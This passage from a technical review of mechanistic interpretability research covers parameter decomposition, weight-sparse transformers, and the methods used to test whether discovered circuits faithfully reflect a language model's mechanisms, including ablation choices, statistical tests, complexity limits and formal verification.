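The middle factor uses only the entries of u_q and u_k that belong to that head.

In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, one head put about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so someone analysing the layer head by head would label it the previous-token head. One query part and one key part, each important on more than 96% of tokens, accounted for much of this behaviour. The same pair also directed other heads in the layer to recent tokens. Ablating the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them, while ablating any other query part made no noticeable difference.

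Another query part responded to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It usually mattered only when the verb followed a word such as "it" or "there", because two key parts responded to those words. This pairing of query and key parts worked mainly in two heads, and it sometimes made a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

### A pronoun circuit

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out why, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of parts that would keep the prediction even when an optimiser chose what to do with the rest. This left 150 parts. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly each part affected later ones, and the two largest contributions to "her" came through these routes:

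1. At "princess", parts of the first MLP respond to words associated with women. An attention layer copies this information to "lost", where it promotes "her".
2. At "lost", MLP parts detect a verb and promote pronouns that could follow it.

Ablating the attention part that writes the information about gender changed the model's top prediction to "his".

When the researchers searched without the optimiser, they found six parts, along much the same routes, that were enough to give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the whole model did. The same parts also worked for "The lady lost". But with an adversarial choice of the remaining parts, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts can produce the answer, but the model also needs other parts to suppress competing predictions. Under the same kind of attack, the 150-part circuit still gave a probability of 0.443, although the researchers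 explained only its main routes.

For the prompt "The prince lost", a similar search found 160 parts, including 95 of the 150 in the princess circuit. The six-part version for "prince" predicted "his" even on the princess prompt, which suggests that the model defaults to male pronouns.

### Editing a part by hand

If a part does one job, changing it should change only that job. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a part active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They replaced its write direction with one that raises the logit of "o", so that the model would turn emoticons into surprised faces.

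The edit worked, but conventional training did better with enough data. A small low-rank correction to the same matrix, trained on 947 examples, had fewer side effects for a given success rate. When trained on only ten examples, the correction had fewer side effects near emoticons but more elsewhere. The experiment shows that at least one part of the decomposition was meaningful enough to edit. The researchers had picked a behaviour for which the decomposition contained several specialised parts, so the result doesn't establish that such edits would work for most behaviours.

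### Larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied parameter decomposition to models with up to 8 billion parameters, but split only one matrix in each of three models. Their method, ASPD, pairs each part with one latent of a sparse autoencoder and switches the part on only when that latent is active. ASPD trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's output directly, so the training signal doesn't have to pass back through the later layers.

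Cao and colleagues compared ASPD and VPD on an MLP matrix in Gemma-2-2B by asking a language model which of five examples did not belong to a given part. It was right 62% of the time for ASPD and 20% of the time, the chance rate, for VPD. VPD's parts were also often active on the same tokens, with an average overlap of 0.44 compared with 0.03 for ASPD. Also training VPD to match the matrix's output improved its results, but they remained worse than ASPD's.

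These results suggest that VPD does not transfer easily to larger models. They are weaker evidence of how well it would work on a whole large model after careful tuning, since Bushnaq and colleagues report that several of its settings need adjusting for each new model. ASPD also omits VPD's main safeguard against invented mechanisms, the requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried this requirement but left it out after finding mixed or negative effects. ASPD's parts are easier to interpret, but they have not been tested in this way.

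Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has yet tested whether parameter decomposition separates real connections from interference when the interference is known. The method also assumes that mechanisms add up in the weights, an assumption that Olah and colleagues questioned in their work on interference.

### Training with most weights at zero

Weight-sparse training tries to make the original model easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the number, usually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at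 many points in the network.

Each neuron in a transformer with sparse weight matrices can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so spreading a feature over many coordinates uses up scarce connections. Sparsity also gives the coordinates a meaning they lack in an ordinary transformer, because rotating the residual stream would make the sparse matrices dense.

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or double closing quotation mark. They learned an on/off mask for every node. A node is a neuron, an attention channel (one coordinate of a query, key or value), or a point where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. They trained the mask to minimise both the task loss and the number of nodes kept, holding deleted nodes at their average activations. They usually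 aimed for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

### How the model closes a quotation mark

The circuit for closing quotation marks has only 12 nodes and nine connections. It works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP read the opening token. One is positive for both kinds of quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
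2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. A positive value promotes a double closing mark, and a negative value promotes a single one.

The two neurons and two attention channels in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that someone could find such a circuit without knowing the task in advance. Some of this circuit's nodes had the same meaning throughout the training data, but others did not.

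Researchers used a circuit for nested lists to predict when the full, unpruned sparse model would fail. One head in the circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens, and a high average makes a later head close two brackets. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. The model should therefore fail on long nested lists, and it did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also made the sparse model close two brackets instead of one. These failures are better evidence for the circuit than its score on its own task, because the researchers predicted them from the mechanism.

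Other circuits were less tidy. The main channels in the nested-list circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and on harder tasks the model still spread concepts over several nodes that also had other functions.

### Circuit size and capability

The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of the ordinary model with the same overall loss on Python code. Making a model of a given size sparser led to smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights led to smaller circuits and better predictions.

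The main obstacle is computing power. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as ordinary models of similar ability. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce frontier models or to explain existing ones completely.

They therefore tried to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one with "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations before each attention and MLP layer. Training aims to make the translations accurate and to make hybrids that begin in one model and finish in the other match the ordinary model's predictions. A researcher can then change one interpretable node in the sparse model and translate the change into the ordinary model.

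When Gao and colleagues changed the node for the type of quotation mark, the ordinary model's probability of a single closing mark rose steeply. Changing a node for whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These two cases show that the bridges can transfer some features to the ordinary model, but they don't show that it uses the same circuits.

### A replication with unfaithful circuits

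A replication in February 2026 trained similar models on short stories in simple English and extracted circuits for three tasks. Sparse models had smaller circuits than an ordinary model on two tasks, but their advantage was smaller and less consistent on the third. The circuits looked interpretable, but four tests suggested they did not always show what the full model was doing.

One test used a nonsense task that the model had no reason to have learned, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about ten nodes. Pruning can therefore construct a behaviour from existing parts of the model, although real behaviours seem to need fewer nodes.

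A second test compared attention patterns. In the full model, one head attended strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the same head attended equally to every token. The circuit still gave the right answer because its value nodes responded almost only to names, but it left out how the model finds the name.

The third test compared each node's activity before and after pruning. One node's activity was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the pruned one. Another node classified questions in the pruned model but not in the full one.

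The last test was whether the circuits generalised like the full model. In sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person. The pruning data always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. On new sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on the new sentences.

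These failures are a serious problem for the pruning method, but they don't settle whether sparse training makes models easier to understand. The replication also replaced deleted nodes with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used average activations. Using averages gave much larger circuits, with around 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task, but according to the replication these may have been more faithful.

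Rescaling is another possible cause. A pruned model has smaller activations, so the final normalisation step amplifies the few that remain. Fixing the scale at its original value made the circuits larger. This change improved generalisation in the larger of two models but worsened it in the smaller one.

Gao and colleagues had already cautioned that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness. They had also shown that deleting a circuit's nodes from the otherwise intact model badly damaged its performance, which is evidence that the nodes matter but not that they play the same role in the full model as in the pruned one.

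Bushnaq and colleagues expect similar problems wherever researchers find a circuit by switching off everything else at once, as their six-part pronoun circuit illustrates. They propose testing many partial removals instead, including adversarial ones. It is unknown whether sparse models would still have smaller circuits under that test.

Sparse models can also be studied without pruning, by examining their weights one at a time. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) does this for Gao and colleagues' code model and for a sparse and an ordinary model trained on simple stories, with Pythia-70M as a further comparison. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the ordinary ones. This supports the case for sparse training itself, but a single weight can take part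 in many circuits, so explaining it is only a first step towards explaining a behaviour.

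## How can one tell whether a discovered circuit is the one the model uses?

A circuit can produce the right answers through a different computation from the full model's, as several of the pruned pronoun circuits did, so a good faithfulness score does not establish that the model works the same way. Researchers get stronger evidence by comparing the circuit with random subgraphs, testing the search method on models whose circuits they already know, and checking that the circuit recurs across examples and matters mainly for its own task. Even if a circuit passes all these tests, other circuits might pass them too.

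### How the choice of ablation changes the score

A faithfulness score depends on how the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* compares seven earlier studies of circuits and notes that no two used the same method. It then scores the Mary-and-John circuit in several ways. Wang and colleagues' score of 87% came from replacing whole heads with their average activations, at the token positions where the circuit didn't need them. Reasonable changes to this procedure moved the score in both directions:

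| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use activations from a corrupted sentence instead of averages | Lower |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more reference sentences | Higher |
| Test sentences where the repeated name comes first, not second | Higher |
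| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

The edge version is arguably the fairest, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections. A score well over 100% would have made them much less confident in the circuit.

The last row matters because averaging before or after computing the percentage can give different scores. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so averaging first gives the circuit a score of 100%. Scoring each sentence first gives 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. The circuit doesn't match the model on either sentence, but averaging first hides this because the errors cancel. With the real circuit, scores for the middle half of the sentences covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands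 of percent.

In a very small model, one can see exactly why a circuit passes one version of the test and fails another. One of the compiled Tracr models outputs the proportion of characters so far that are x. For "y x z x w", it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4. One edge runs directly from the input to an attention head, which uses it only to get each token's position.

Suppose a circuit leaves out an edge that gives a head information about positions. If the experimenter replaces the edge's activation with its activation on another five-character string, the circuit still works perfectly because the positions are the same. If the experimenter uses zeros instead, the head loses the positions and the circuit fails.

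The type of ablation also changes what counts as a bad score. In a circuit that Pythia-2.8B uses to recall which of three sports an athlete plays, averaging the activations of the whole model leaves it guessing, with about 33% accuracy. Patching in activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport gives 0%, because the patch supplies a wrong answer. The circuit itself also scored 0% with this kind of patching, and far better with averages. (The researchers who proposed it wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit.)

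The choice of ablation therefore affects what a circuit must include to count as faithful. Under zero ablation, the circuit must contain everything GPT-2 small needs to complete the Mary-and-John sentence, including whatever makes it predict a name at all, whereas under mean ablation it only needs the parts that choose between the names. Neither method is wrong, but a faithfulness score means little without a description of the ablation procedure.

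### Comparison with random circuits

Many subgraphs might score well on an easy test, so it helps to know how a random one would do. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this idea into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. They began with three strict tests that an ideal circuit should pass:

- Equivalence: the circuit should outscore the full model on about half the prompts, here between 40% and 60%.
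- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge should change the circuit's score more than removing an edge from an irrelevant path would. For comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
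|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation, in a small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The Tracr results suggest that the tests are reasonable, since those circuits are correct by construction. Passing the equivalence or independence test is still weak evidence, because it only means that the test found no violation in the data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

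The equivalence test also depends only on whether the circuit or the model scores higher on each prompt, not on the size of the difference, so a circuit can fail it and still approximate the model well. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every prompt fails, while one that scores 5 too high on half the prompts and 5 too low on the rest passes.

The minimality failures are easier to interpret. Removing about half the edges of the greater-than circuit, or about 20% of those in the Mary-and-John circuit, had little effect on faithfulness.

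All four circuits from trained models did much better than random ones. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the other two beat random circuits containing 30%. This test is easier to pass than it may seem, because even a large random circuit is likely to miss some edges the task needs. If a task needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit keeps each edge with probability 0.9, it keeps all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. Beating such circuits therefore shows that the chosen edges matter, but not that they form the whole mechanism.

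Removing a circuit was less informative. On all four tasks, it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size drawn from the remaining edges. But on both GPT-2 tasks, patching the circuit's edges with corrupted activations did more damage than patching every edge in the model. This did not happen with zero ablation, so Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

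### Models whose circuits are known

Researchers can check a search method directly on a model whose circuit is known. ACDC's original evaluation included two such models, built with Tracr, and the results were disappointing. Atkinson and Prakash report that, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, ACDC averaged 0.596 across all tasks and subnetwork probing averaged 0.692.

The earlier errors were partly due to the answer key. Conmy and colleagues had counted an edge as correct if the model needed it under zero ablation, but the algorithms searched with activations from corrupted inputs. The key for the proportion model therefore included the edge that carries only positions, which is not needed when activations come from corrupted inputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports a new comparison in which the key matched the ablation, and subnetwork probing and head importance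 scoring were adapted to score edges. ACDC and the two adapted methods then recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly.

A three-way tie at the maximum score gives little basis for choosing a method. Compiled models are tiny, and their weights may be much tidier than those of trained models. Training a model to contain a chosen circuit gives a harder test. On the model that Mueller and colleagues trained this way for the Mary-and-John task, EAP-IG did far better than exact patching. Success on such models shows that a method can find the kind of circuit someone built in, but not that circuits in ordinary language models are of that kind.

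### Consistency and specificity

If a circuit is the model's mechanism for a task, most of its parts should appear whenever the model does that task, and removing them should harm that task more than it harms unrelated tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested both properties in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the Mary-and-John task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

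For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every node and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit contained the nodes that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. They used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a relevance signal. They also used two kinds of node, components (whole attention heads and MLPs, roughly 200 to 1,200 per model) and neurons (individual MLP units, about 230,000 to 350,000 per model).

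Consistency is the share of a typical prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, Li and Subramani set a circuit's nodes to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy on 200 new prompts:

specificity gap = drop from removing the task's own circuit − average drop from removing the other five tasks' circuits

| Nodes and scoring method | Median consistency | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
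|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits made of components were consistent but barely specific to their tasks. For most tasks, removing the task's circuit hurt accuracy more than removing a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLPs. But removing another task's circuit did nearly as much harm as removing the task's own. The circuits for different tasks shared many components, especially MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 14 MLPs and three heads. One of those heads attended mainly to the start-of-text marker.

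A gap near zero could also arise because removing several whole MLPs is a drastic intervention. If removing either circuit takes accuracy to zero, the drops are equal even if the circuits do different things. Replacing activations with averages led to the same conclusions, so the result is less likely to be a side effect of zeroing. Li and Subramani also removed only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. This usually harmed other tasks at least as much as the circuit's own task. The exception was addition, where the removal eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks.

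Neurons gave the opposite result. In a model with 300,000 neurons, each prompt's circuit has 30,000, and a consistency of 3.9% means that only about 1,200 of them are in the task's circuit. That circuit therefore leaves out almost all the neurons that the method marked as important on any one prompt. Most tasks still depended heavily on the neurons in their own circuit, and less on those in other tasks' circuits. But for the Mary-and-John task, removing its circuit's neurons had no effect on accuracy.

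In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, circuits of SAE latents were about as specific as circuits of neurons and only slightly more consistent.

The scoring method also had a large effect on which components a circuit contained. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. A circuit's contents could therefore depend more on the scoring method than on the task.

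Low consistency might mean that the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts, as Rai and colleagues found for variants of a single task. In their results, edge overlap was a rough guide to whether the mechanisms differed. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that each worked on the other's prompts, 0.55 for pairs in which only one did, and 0.45 for pairs in which neither did.

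### Several circuits can be equally faithful

All these tests assume that there is one right circuit to find. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a small example that shows how this can fail. A network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1, and six components:

| Component | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computes | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ XOR x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ | x₂ XOR x₂ |

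The output is the XOR of all six. Anything XORed with itself is 0, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and v₆ is always 0. The output is therefore x₂.

Of the 64 possible subsets of components, 16 give the right output on every input. The smallest is v₁ alone. The pair v₂ and v₄ also works, because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) is x₂. Three similar pairs work too. None of these five circuits contains a smaller one that works. Testing faithfulness, even on every possible input, therefore can't determine which one the model uses.

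If we preferred the smallest circuit, we would choose v₁. But in the full network, ablating any one of v₁ to v₅ changes the output, so all five seem necessary. A search that removes one component at a time would drop v₆ and then stop, leaving a circuit five times as large as it needs to be.

The meaning of a circuit's parts can also be ambiguous. A unit whose output is high only when both its inputs are high computes AND if high stands for "true", but OR if high stands for "false", because its output is then false only when both inputs are false. Interventions narrow the choice of interpretations but don't always settle it, because one algorithm can match several subspaces of a network, with every swap of activations having the effect that the algorithm predicts.

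Whether it matters that several circuits can be faithful depends on what the explanation is for. If two circuits correctly predict when a model will fail, or how its output will respond to a change, a researcher can use either. Wang and colleagues' prediction that repeating "Mary" would cause more errors was useful whether or not another circuit would have predicted it too. Non-uniqueness is a bigger problem for claims about what a model doesn't do. If one faithful circuit for judging job applications doesn't use gender, another might, so the first is no evidence that the model doesn't use it.

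When several circuits can each produce the same behaviour, a better target may be a set of components that includes at least one member of every working circuit. In the XOR network, v₁, v₂ and v₃ form such a set, and removing all three disables all 16 circuits. Being sure of switching off a behaviour requires a set like this, because removing one working circuit could leave another intact. A researcher who wants a single account of the mechanism can also require the explanation to pass several kinds of test, not only faithfulness.

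### Why exact searches are intractable

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how the difficulty of finding any small, faithful circuit grows with the size of the network. They proved their results for MLPs with individual neurons as nodes, so the results also bear on neuron-level searches in transformers, which contain MLPs.

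One basic problem is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full network on a single input. This problem is NP-complete, which means that an efficient method for it would also solve a large class of famously hard problems. It remains hard when the search is limited to shallow networks or small circuits. Under standard assumptions, there is also no efficient algorithm that can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within whatever percentage of the smallest size the user chooses.

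Finding a circuit that matches the network on every input is probably harder than finding one that matches on a single input. A proposed circuit can be checked on one input with a single run, but a network with 100 binary input variables has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, so even checking a proposed circuit may be infeasible. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the every-input version belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe are harder than NP-complete ones. They suggest that this difference in difficulty helps explain why circuits can look faithful on a test set and fail on other inputs.

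An efficient algorithm can find a quasi-minimal circuit, which works and contains at least one neuron that it can't do without. Removing the network's neurons one by one, in any order, must break the behaviour at some point, because the full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't. A binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons. The circuit may contain any number of useless neurons besides the essential one.

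Adolfi and colleagues argue that because ACDC runs in a reasonable time, it is well suited to finding circuits of this kind but unlikely to find truly minimal ones. This would explain why Shi and colleagues could remove so many edges from published circuits, although researchers found those circuits by hand rather than with ACDC.

These are worst-case results, and trained networks could have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, but they describe some ways around the problem. Computer scientists have good practical solvers for many NP-complete problems, and one can translate the single-input search into a form those solvers accept. Other questions become manageable when there are few candidates to check. For example, checking whether any combination of ten chosen neurons is essential on a given input takes at most 1,024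 runs.

### Guarantees over a range of inputs

Hadad and colleagues looked for guarantees weaker than faithfulness on every input but stronger than a good score on a sample. They used a neural network verifier, a program that can prove bounds on a network's outputs for a whole region of inputs. They joined the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input, then used the verifier to try to prove that their outputs never differed by more than a set tolerance within the region.

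They removed components one at a time from small image-recognition networks, keeping each removal only if the verifier could prove that the circuit still matched the network on all slightly altered versions of the chosen images. An ordinary search checked only sample images. The table shows the average circuit size, in neurons for the handwritten digits and in image filters for the rest, and the share of the ordinary circuits that held up across the whole region:

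| Images | Size, ordinary search | Ordinary circuits that held up | Size, verified search | Time, verified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

None of the verified circuits failed, because their construction guarantees this, and they were only slightly larger than the circuits found by ordinary searches. The ordinary searches took less than a second, but more than half of their circuits failed on every dataset, even though the altered images differed only slightly from the ones used to find the circuits.

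The verifier can also cover a range of values for the components outside the circuit, which removes some of the arbitrariness of choosing between zeros and averages. If a circuit gives the right output whatever values the other components take, restoring some of those components can't break it. Hadad and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, removing components one at a time then leads to a circuit with no smaller working circuit inside it. Without this property, adding a component can break a working circuit, as adding v₂ to v₁ does in the XOR network.

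A smaller working circuit might still exist elsewhere in the network. To find out how much smaller it could be, researchers looked for small sets of components such that every working circuit must include at least one component from each set. The minimum number of components needed to include one from every set is a lower limit on circuit size. In some runs, the circuit they had found was exactly this size, proving that no smaller circuit would work.

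The guarantees cover only the neighbourhood of particular images, and current verifiers can't handle large language models. A proof that a circuit's outputs match the model's also doesn't rule out other circuits that match, so it resolves the doubts about sampling but not about whether the model uses that circuit's mechanism.

### An attempt to explain five predictions

A circuit can also fail more simply, by explaining nothing. David, who led a project in the SPAR research programme, tried to explain ordinary predictions by GPT-2 small completely, using SAE latents and the edges between them. The project followed Marks and colleagues' method for sparse feature circuits, with the loss as its metric.

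The standard was that each step back through the graph should add to the story. The last step should be the easiest, because the latent with the most influence on the output ought to promote the token that the model predicts:

| Prompt | Model's top prediction | Tokens that the top latent promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")", 82% | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan", 81% | Surnames of various Michaels |
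| Make America Great | "Again", 95% | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question", 6% | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello", 9% | Code |

David counted only the first and fourth as correct. For each of those two, among the three earlier latents with the strongest edges into the top one, two had no clear meaning and the third responded to casual exclamations. Two of the three were the same for both prompts, although a closing parenthesis and a line from *Hamlet* have little in common. This resembles the lack of specificity in circuits of heads and MLPs.

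David judged the attempt a failure because the graphs didn't explain the model's predictions. Individual latents were often informative, and ablating one with a clear meaning usually had a sensible effect. But a reader could learn as much from a list of latents without any edges. David concluded that SAEs approximate each layer too locally for their latents to combine into full explanations, and that cross-layer transcoders work better because they approximate the whole computation.

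Five prompts are enough to show that the method doesn't reliably explain GPT-2 small, but not to show why. Looking at only the strongest latent may miss predictions that depend on several weaker ones. The project didn't run a cross-layer transcoder on the same prompts and instead relied for comparison on Anthropic's published examples, such as two-digit addition in a much larger model. A more readable graph from a cross-layer transcoder would also need separate tests, because these transcoders can skip steps that the model takes.
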